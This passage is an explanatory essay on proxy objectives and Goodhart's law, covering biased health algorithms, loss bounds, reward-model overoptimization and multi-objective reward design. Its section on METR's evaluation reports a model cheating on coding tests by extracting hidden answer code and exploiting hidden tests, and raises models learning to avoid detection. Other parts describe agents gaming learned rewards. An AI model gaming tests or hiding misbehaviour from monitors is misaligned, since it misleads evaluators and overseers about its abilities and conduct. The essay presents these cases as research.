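The two results fit together because illness leads to spending only when a patient gets care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

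To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This correction raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label, which is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

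| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A better label nearly doubled the share of Black patients to 26.7%, still far below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm knows in advance, so the change in the table probably shows more realistically what a new label can achieve.

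Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this label, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

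The new label is still a proxy. A count of conditions gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure. The health systems also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the program, which may not be true of everyone.

### How large the loss can be

If a proxy is never far from the target value, the damage has a limit. Let f(x) be the proxy score of option x, with higher scores better, and V(x) its target value. As before, x_V is the best option by V and x_f the best by f. The loss can be split into three parts:

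V(x_V) − V(x_f) = [V(x_V) − f(x_V)] + [f(x_V) − f(x_f)] + [f(x_f) − V(x_f)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no option has a higher proxy score than x_f. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If f and V never differ by more than d, each of these amounts is at most d, so

loss ≤ 2d

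If the proxy differs from the true value by at most d, the loss can be as large as 2d. With d = 10, the proxy could give a score of 90 both to an option worth 100 and to one worth 80. If the program picks the option worth 80, the loss is 20.

The loss is usually smaller than the limit of 2d. In the trip example, suppose again that the fourth cost function is correct and the program uses the third, which leaves out the flights' other warming effects. The third function underestimates the cost of the one-stop flight by 84 euros and the direct flight by 52 euros, but gives the correct costs for the train and the coach. The limit of 2d is therefore 168 euros. Because the program chooses the direct flight and the train's score is correct, the three-part formula gives a tighter limit of 52 euros, and the actual loss is 21 euros.

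Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a related limit in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* and point out that overrating an option can do more harm than underrating one. Underrating an excellent option does little harm if the proxy scores another good option correctly. But if the proxy greatly overrates even one option, the search can select it, however accurate the other scores are.

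High average accuracy in a proxy does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about 999,999 options worth between 0 and 100, but gives a score of 101 to one option worth 0. Its average error is only about 0.0001, and a test on a random sample of options would almost certainly miss the mistake. Yet a thorough search for the highest score will return the worthless option, at a loss of up to 100.

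Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks are often close to this worst case when a program must choose a policy using only past data. Most possible policies are bad, and the data usually cover too few to judge them all. Some bad policies will therefore look excellent by chance, and the program is likely to choose one of them.

### Choosing the best of 100

Random errors in a proxy do not always ruin the result. Suppose the values V of the options are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score is f = V + X, where the error X has the same distribution and is independent of V. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

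The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest proxy score averages 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is error. The expected value of the chosen option is therefore about 1.77, whereas choosing by V directly would give an average of 2.51.

| Options compared | Best proxy score | Expected value of that option | Best value if V were visible |
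|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The expected value rises in every row, so a harder search still improves the result. But the loss also rises, from 0.45 to 1.13, and the proxy overstates the chosen option's value by a growing amount. Decision theorists call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. A search using this proxy must cover roughly 3,000 options to match the result of searching 100 options whose values are visible.

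### Errors with heavy tails

The favorable result depends on how rare very large errors are. If errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that an extreme score almost always requires a high V. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough to produce the highest scores without any contribution from V.

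Suppose V is still normal but the density of large errors falls as 1/x³. For a high proxy score f, the expected value is then about 3/f, so an option that scores 10 has an expected value of about 0.3, and one that scores 100 about 0.03. Under normal errors, the expected value was f/2 and always rose with the score, but here, beyond a certain point, a higher score mainly indicates a larger error.

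Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value of options that score above a threshold falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises, so the search ends up no better than a random choice. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

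The result is worse than a random choice only under a further condition, such as a trade-off in which raising the error lowers the value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They too find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

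### Language models trained on a proxy

These results matter for language models that companies train against a reward model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues showed that if such training moves a model too far from its starting point, its score on the true objective begins to fall, a pattern they called overoptimization.

Developers commonly respond with a penalty on that movement. Training then maximizes

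average reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers differ from those of the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails.

Suppose the original model gives an answer that scores above t with probability 1/t². It scores above a million once in a trillion answers. A new model that gives such answers once in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, although nearly all its answers are the same as before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015. If the original probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

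Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the rewards of two open-source reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This is reassuring about those two models, but the rewards are only indirect evidence about the models' errors. The favourable theorems also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Judging by its title, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal treatment without that assumption.

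More recent studies focus less on how far a model moves during training and more on which answers the reward model gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) and *Whether or Where?* (2026) trace the damage mainly to errors among the highest-scoring answers. The 2022 curves therefore describe a real danger but do not establish a safe amount of training for every reward model.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

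The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people use it to control something. Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to serve the value it stands for. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy, as when picking the highest-scoring of 100 options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

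The extremal variant occurs when a search reaches options unlike those on which the proxy was tested. For example, a formula that perfectly fits how wind speed varies with height in the lowest layer of the atmosphere can be wrong above that layer, where the relationship is different. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and come without warning.

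In the causal variant, acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal. A company might use accurate wind measurements to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they alter the wind there and the measurements are no longer accurate.

The adversarial variant involves people with aims of their own. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts how the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi tried to exterminate rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, which produced more tails.

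These variants call for different remedies. In the 100-option example, halving the score removes the regressional error from the estimate. Correcting an extremal error requires data from the new region, and correcting a causal one requires a model of what the intervention will change. Statistics alone cannot fix the adversarial variant, because people can also adapt to the corrected measure.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the classification, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some force, because when errors are normally distributed, the proxy remains useful however hard one searches, rather than collapsing. The regressional variant is still worth separating from the others because it occurs with every imperfect proxy, even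 when nobody cheats and nothing changes.

The hospital algorithm fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Cost depends on both illness and access to care, so selecting patients with high costs also selects patients with good access. This error consistently puts patients with poor access at a disadvantage, and unlike random error, it does not average out with more data.

### Means treated as ends

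A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding steps towards a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes she enjoys them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

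They use a system with three states to show how serious the mistake can be. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0. From there, the system can try to reach an intermediate state. It loses 1 point on each attempt and succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the ordinary state.

Let ε be 1% and M be 100. A system that always tries to move on earns an average of 0.97 points per step. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, because being there is a promising sign, and scores the other two states correctly. Always trying to move on earns 1.03 points per step by the proxy, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The system that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

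Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even slightly mixing means and ends leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They identify two features that make a task vulnerable: high-reward states are hard to visit often, and some states that lead towards high reward give little themselves but are easy to revisit.

Common ways of training reward models can mix expected future reward into the learned reward. People who compare two short recordings of a system's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. The standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the recordings, so it counts the promising position as a reward in itself. In the simplest case, where people compare single steps, the learned reward equals the expected future reward up to a constant.

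A similar failure occurred in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which a system learned to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function trained on human judgments. The player must cross a ladder to get a key. The system climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting reward from the learned function without getting the key.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and then gradually lengthen the time. A reward model trained on their sessions might reward each short success. Because a cured patient would have no more of these successes, the AI therapist could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

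This case is hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. A developer who noticed the repetition could correct it, but the system might then settle on another intermediate step. Designers can still reward intermediate steps, since there are known ways to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.

### When cheating raises the score

Tests of AI systems also use proxies, because a score on a set of tasks stands in for ability. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered the limits of one such proxy when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test contains more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

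METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

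The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three treatments directly measures how well the model works within the rules. Counting every attempt as a failure is likely to underestimate this ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting every attempt as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level.

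METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also describes a second proxy problem. Detected cheating is only a proxy for cheating, so training that reduces detected cheating may not reduce cheating overall. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less often, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

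### When a proxy is good enough

The limit on errors can also show when a choice is safe. If no proxy score is off by more than d, and the winning option's score exceeds every other by more than 2d, the winner is also the best by the target value. Even if the proxy overrates the winner by d and underrates another option by d, those errors account for only 2d of the gap between them.

The London to New York route nearly passes this test. One flight's estimated emissions are 57 kg below the typical 466 kg. If every estimate were within 6.3% of the true value, the two errors could add up to at most about 55 kg, and the ranking would be certain. But 6.3% is the median error, so half of the estimates are less accurate. The flight with the lower estimate is still more likely than not to be the cleaner one, especially if the two estimates share some errors, which would cancel out in the comparison.

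A proxy can also be good enough to choose an option but not to predict its value. With normal errors of equal size, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, but its expected value is half its score. A new rating of that option, with an independent error, would average 1.77 rather than 3.55. If such ratings stop rising as the search continues, more optimization is no longer helping.

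If errors vary more for some options than for others, the option with the highest score may not have the highest expected value. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of 2, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. If values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and both values and errors are normally distributed, an option's expected value is its score divided by one plus its error variance. The expected value is then 1 for the first option and 1.6 for the second.

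Buckman and colleagues recommend a more cautious version of this adjustment, which they call pessimism. The program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each option's score, so an option with little evidence behind it needs a much higher score than the others before the penalty to be chosen. The best penalty is generally above zero but below the maximum, because too large a penalty rules out good options along with overrated ones.

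Pessimism protects only against errors that show up as uncertainty. The hospital algorithm had ample data on costs and predicted them well for both Black and White patients, so a penalty for uncertain cost predictions would probably have changed the ranking little. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which the algorithm did not predict.

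## Can several values be combined into one number?

Even if a hospital could measure illness perfectly and an airline knew the exact warming effect of every flight, a program that returns a single option would still need a rule for how much extra cost to accept for a given reduction in harm. Bell and colleagues write that no magic formula exists for these "vexing value trade-offs". Designers use several rules, and each assumes something different about which gains can make up for which losses. The four trips from the first section show how much the results can differ.

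| Rule | Result | Assumption about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Pareto-optimal trips | All four | None, except that less of each attribute is better |
| Minimize price + carbon + time | B, direct flight | An hour or a kilogram is always worth the same number of euros |
| Minimize price, with at most 100 kg of CO2 | D, coach | Nothing makes up for exceeding 100 kg, and staying further below it earns nothing |
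| Minimize carbon, and use price only to break ties | C, train | No saving makes up for even the smallest extra emission |

On price and time alone, the coach would not be Pareto-optimal, because the one-stop flight is both cheaper and faster. Almost anyone would discard such an option, but many others often remain. Among 1,000 random options whose attributes are unrelated, seven or eight are Pareto-optimal on average with two attributes, and about 29 with three. To choose one of those 29, somebody has to decide what one attribute is worth in terms of another.

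### How weights decide the outcome

A weighted sum multiplies each attribute by a number and adds the results. Reiter, Schmidt and Stiglmayr (2024) use one to plan an on-demand bus service in which vehicles follow a fixed line but can skip stops and turn around when empty. Their program maximizes

c₁ × accepted passengers + c₂ × saved distance

The saved distance is the distance the accepted passengers would have driven separately minus the distance the vehicles drive, measured in minutes of travel. Reiter and colleagues tested the program on invented requests for a real bus line in Würzburg, Germany.

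In one test with two vehicles and 20 requests, the program found the true optimum for each of two weightings. Weights of 1 for passengers and 10 for distance produced a plan that accepted 40% of the passengers and saved 7 minutes. Reversing the weights produced a plan that accepted everyone but added 22 minutes of driving compared with the passengers driving themselves.

The weights are easier to judge as exchange rates. Under the first setting, an extra passenger is worth six seconds of saved distance, and under the second, ten minutes. The twelve extra passengers add 29 minutes, or about 2.4 minutes each, so the choice between these two plans depends on whether a passenger is worth more than that, which the study's data cannot settle. The paper's appendix attaches c₁ to distance and c₂ to passengers, so a programmer who combined its formula with the weights in the main text would get the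 opposite priorities.

Some of the service's promises are constraints, so no weights can override them. Passengers wait at most 15 minutes, ride for at most three times as long as the direct journey, and never travel away from their destination. A constraint also implies an exchange rate between values, although nobody has to state it. Without the last of these promises, the vehicles saved about 3 more minutes of distance on average, but 7.7% of passengers rode in the wrong direction for part of their trip.

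Priorities can change the form of a solution as well as its numbers. *Multimodal Transportation Pricing Alliance Design* (Cummings, Vaze and colleagues, 2023) models joint fares for public transport and ride-hailing in Greater Boston. In the model, flat fares do better when the partners mainly want to reduce the miles vehicles drive, while discounts that vary by area do better when they care more about access to transport.

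A weight can also have almost no effect. *An Eco-Friendly Tourism Trip Planner Driven by Z-Number Uncertainty* (Nuriyev, Al-Dabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans day trips in five cities. It gives a weight of 0.70 to the ratings of the attractions, 0.20 to carbon, 0.10 to travel time and 0.10 to the reliability of the travel times. Before applying the carbon weight, the program divides a trip's emissions by 76.8 kg, the amount a car would emit by driving at 50 km/h for the whole eight-hour day. Actual trips emit at most about 12 kg, so the weighted carbon term never exceeds 0.031 and is typically about 0.006. Nuriyev and colleagues call it "nearly inert". Dividing by 12 kg instead would have made the term more than six times as large with the same weight.

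The planner's trips nevertheless emitted 19.3% less carbon than those of a simpler planner. Both planners used the same weak carbon term, so it cannot explain the difference. Nuriyev and colleagues attribute the reduction to the way their program handles uncertain travel times, which leads it to choose short, predictable journeys. They did not test other carbon weights. Someone who saw only the weight of 0.20 and the lower emissions could easily conclude that the carbon term had caused the reduction.

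Cost-benefit analysts often base the weights on market prices. Bell and colleagues warn that markets may work badly and that analysts tend to leave out benefits without a market price. They also describe a more gradual method, in which an analyst shows the decision maker one Pareto-optimal option and how much of one objective would be lost for each unit gained of another by moving to nearby options. The decision maker then chooses which way to move, if at all.

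### An option that no weights can select

Suppose an airport must choose one of three night routes, which cause different amounts of noise in two villages.

| Route | Noise in each village | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Louder village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0 and 10 | 7 | **5** | **3** | 10 |
| Middle | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| East | 10 and 0 | **3** | **5** | 7 | 10 |

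The middle route is Pareto-optimal because each of the other routes is worse for one village, but no choice of weights gives it the lowest weighted noise. If the first village has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted noise is 10(1 − w) for the west route and 10w for the east route. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or less, while the middle route's weighted noise is always 6. If the middle route instead caused noise of 4 in each village, it would have the lowest weighted noise for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

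Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the airport can alternate between the west and east routes. If it can, each village gets an average of 5, which is better than 6. If it must fix one route for decades, many people would choose the middle route as the fairest.

Other formulas can select the middle route. The airport could minimize the noise in the louder village, or set a target of at most 7 for each village, which only the middle route meets. Bell and colleagues also describe minimizing the distance to an ideal point, here a noise level of zero in both villages. With equal weights, the straight-line distance is 10 for the outer routes and about 8.5 for the middle one, so a single number can favor the middle route even though a weighted sum cannot.

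These formulas also rest on assumptions. A program that minimizes noise in the louder village would rank a route with noise of 9.9 in both villages above the west route, which leaves one village with no noise. The distance formula still needs weights.

Weighted sums have the same limit when analysts use them to explore the available options. Reiter and colleagues approximate the Pareto-optimal bus plans by solving the problem with three sets of weights and joining the results with lines. If a plan like the middle route exists between those results, no choice of weights would reveal it.

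### Strict priority and the real numbers

Under strict priority, which mathematicians call a lexicographic order, a less important value counts only when options tie on the more important one. If carbon comes before price, a trip that emits 10.000 kg and costs 500 euros ranks above one that emits 10.001 kg and costs 50. Exact ties almost never occur when a quantity can vary continuously, so price would hardly ever affect the choice.

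No function can represent this order over two continuous quantities by giving each option a real number. Economists usually credit the result to Gerard Debreu, who published a paper on representing preferences by numbers in 1954. Write (x, y) for an option, with higher values better and x more important than y, and suppose that a function u did represent the order. The proof runs as follows:

1. For every x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between these two numbers lies at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers.
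2. If x′ is greater than x, even (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1). The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, and each value of x has a fraction of its own.
3. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single list, but they cannot do this with all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to go round, so u cannot exist.

The result matters less for a computer, which stores quantities to a limited number of digits. If emissions are in whole kilograms and prices in whole euros up to 1,000, then 1,001 × kilograms + euros reproduces the priority exactly. A program can also compare emissions first, and prices only if emissions are equal, without combining the two.

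The more practical difficulty is that few people would give up 450 euros to avoid a gram of CO2. A designer might therefore treat trips as tied on carbon when their emissions differ by less than 1 kg and let price decide, but this can produce circular preferences. Suppose three trips emit 10.0, 10.8 and 11.6 kg and cost 90, 80 and 70 euros. The second beats the first on price and the third beats the second on price, but the first beats the third on carbon.

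One number can easily represent a strict priority among yes-or-no criteria, though a formula can still get the priority wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains an AI system to propose scientific ideas, using a checklist of five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all criteria it meets. As printed, this formula gives 5 points to an idea that meets every primary criterion and 7 points to one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria. Awarding five points for each primary criterion and one for each secondary criterion would ensure that meeting one more primary criterion always outweighs meeting all four secondary ones.

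### Options that are on a par

All these rules assume that people can say whether one option is better than, worse than or as good as another. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that two options can also be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Her main support is the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone must choose between giving to Oxfam and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, and neither seems better. If the two gifts were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. But if the malaria charity could supply 100 more mosquito nets for the same gift, the choice might be just as hard. In that case, the two original gifts were not equally good. Chang thinks they can still be compared, because people often choose between such options for good reasons. She describes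 options on a par as very different in kind, each better in some respects, and in the same overall neighbourhood of value, like two dissimilar essays that both deserve a B.

Two real numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other, so any formula that gives each option one number rules out parity. If a program gives the train and the direct flight exactly the same score, it will rank the train higher once the train fare drops by one cent.

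Chang also objects to how engineers usually set weights, which is to adjust them until the results look right in a few cases. In her view, comparing particular options should determine the weights, and weights that work in a small sample may fail elsewhere because a value's importance depends on context.

Chang proposes AI systems that can return a fourth answer, "hard choice", besides the first option, the second option or a coin flip. In her example, a hiring program finds that Arun is more productive and Bing is more creative and works better in a team. It reports a hard choice and refers the case to the hiring committee. If the committee commits itself to productivity, the program increases that weight by just enough to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee picks Arun without such a commitment, the program records the choice but leaves the weights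 alone. Chang holds that no prediction of the committee's commitment, however accurate, can replace it, because only an actual commitment changes what the committee has reason to value.

Her project is exploring ways to represent parity, including weights that are ranges instead of single numbers. In the trip example, a traveller who can say only that an hour is worth between 10 and 25 euros could use that range as the weight on time in the fourth cost function, which triples the flights' carbon figures.

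| Trip | Total at 10 euros an hour | Total at 25 euros an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A, one-stop flight | 256 | 361 |
| B, direct flight | 213 | **280.50** |
| C, train | **192** | 297 |
| D, coach | 227 | 452 |

The train beats the one-stop flight and the coach throughout the range, so the program can discard those two. Neither the train nor the direct flight beats the other throughout, so the program reports a hard choice between them. A 5-euro discount on the train does not change this, because the direct flight still wins at 25 euros an hour. This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement argument.

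Critics explain the pattern without parity, for example by saying that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. Chang answers that a person choosing between two teas is the authority on which tastes better to them right now, yet may find that neither does, even after one is slightly improved. This answer is not decisive, because people can fail to notice small differences in their own sensations, just as they can with small differences between rods.

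Another reply is that "better" is vague, so there is no fact about which option is better until someone makes the word more precise. Chang points out that people may settle a vague case arbitrarily, for example by stipulating what counts as a bus, but should not flip a coin to decide which foster home is best for a child. But a defender of the vagueness view could say that flipping a coin is wrong because so much is at stake for the child, not because the homes stand in a fourth relation.

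The table of totals is consistent with all of these accounts, since the range could represent a true value of time that the traveller doesn't know, a vague value, or a real case of parity. Chang accepts that her design might be useful even if her theory is wrong. But the accounts differ on what should happen after the program reports a hard choice. Ignorance should be met with more information and vagueness with a stipulation, while parity leaves room for a commitment. Chang also acknowledges that a program that often reports hard choices needs people to resolve them, which may make it too slow for some uses.

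### One reward for every goal

Whether one number is enough matters especially in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error. The system receives a number, its reward, after each step and tries to maximize the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can be understood this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

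*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the most recent step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. The preferences are over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The table also shows whether a designer can repair a failure of each condition by enlarging the state, which is the information about the situation that the reward can depend on.

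| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it | Does a larger state help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Treating two trips as on a par | No |
| Transitivity | Preferences never form a circle | Putting carbon first, with a tolerance of 1 kg | No |
| Independence | Mixing two outcomes with the same third one, at the same odds, keeps their order | Limiting a booking's expected emissions | No |
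| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Putting safety before everything else | No |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor | Using the same transport out and back | Yes |

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four conditions. Together, these conditions guarantee a number u(h) for each whole history h, such that the better of two gambles has the higher average. A designer can then define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes u, but this may require a record of everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes that requirement. For a step t followed by a history h, it gives

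u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the history counts.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often break such conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is reasonable, but it limits their theorem to goals that people can state consistently. It also means that a designer who infers goals from choices must decide which choices were mistakes.

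### When a larger state helps

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, a system on a grid should always move in the same direction, no matter which, but the state records only its location. In another, the system has two states and two actions and should take a different action in each state.

A similar problem arises when a traveller must use the same transport out and back. Suppose the reward depends only on the current leg and the means of transport. Driving both ways must have a higher total reward than driving out and returning by train, so the reward for the return leg must be higher by car than by train. But taking the train both ways must also have a higher total than taking the train out and driving back, so the reward for the return leg must be higher by train than by car. No such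 reward can meet both conditions. If the state records how the traveller went out, the reward for the return leg can depend on it, which removes the contradiction.

To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues randomly chose which behaviours were acceptable in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all their settings, some of the resulting tasks had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. Random tasks may differ from those that designers care about, so these shares are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. More usefully, Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

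Combining values over time creates a similar difficulty. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes formulas that score a whole outcome from formulas that score each step and add up the results. Suppose the airport can now change routes each night, and its goal is to minimize the noise in the louder village. Over two nights, alternating between west and east gives each village a total of 10, and using the middle route twice gives each village 12, so alternating is better. But if the formula takes the noise in the louder village each night and adds up the results, alternating scores 20 and the middle route scores 12, so the middle route wrongly appears better. If the state records each village's total so far, the designer can count only the increase in the larger total each night, which gives the correct answer.

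Weights that change with circumstances are also easy to handle this way. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that the state can include the context they depend on. If a traveller's time is worth more when they are late, for example, the state only has to include how late they are.

Larger states make learning harder in practice, because the system has more situations to learn about. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion different sequences of 20 actions. A system can feasibly record two noise totals, but usually not everything that has happened.

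### When a larger state does not help

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate on the limits of Markov rewards for multi-objective, risk-sensitive and other tasks. Bowling and colleagues discuss examples of multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

In Bowling and colleagues' example of risk, a system first receives 0 or 1 point at random and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Suppose the goal is to maximize the average total minus three times its variance. Always taking the extra point gives totals of 1 or 2, which score 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Taking the extra point only when the first result was 0 always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first result, and Bowling and colleagues note that recording this result in the state removes the obstacle.

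This repair restores the best behaviour but not the full ranking of behaviours. Under the same goal, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but a coin flip between 0 and 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the certain 0's score of 0. This ranking violates independence, and no reward can reproduce it, because a coin flip's expected reward always lies between the rewards of its two outcomes.

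Limits on averages cause a more serious failure. Suppose a company wants the fastest trips possible, but each booking's expected emissions must not exceed 100 kg. The only options are the direct flight, at 130 kg, and the train, at 10 kg. The best permitted policy is to book the flight with 75% probability and the train otherwise. A single reward can make this mixture optimal only if the flight and the train earn the same reward. Always booking the flight then earns just as much, although it breaks the limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas* observes that a constrained goal may require random choices, whereas a single reward always has an optimal policy without them. If the company instead limited each employee's actual emissions over a year, the state could record the running total, and a large enough penalty could enforce the limit.

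Strict priority between values cannot be captured in one number because it violates continuity, which requires some gamble between the best and worst outcomes to be exactly as good as the outcome in between. If safety always comes before price, a safe cheap trip is better than a safe expensive one, but any chance of a crash makes the cheap trip worse than the expensive one. No gamble between the cheap trip and a crash is therefore exactly as good as the expensive trip. A large penalty for crashes can still produce the right choices when the options are limited. If any difference in crash risk is at least one in a million, and prices differ by at most 1,000 euros, any penalty above a billion euros is enough. In 1953, Melvin Hausner showed how to drop continuity and represent preferences with several numbers instead of one.

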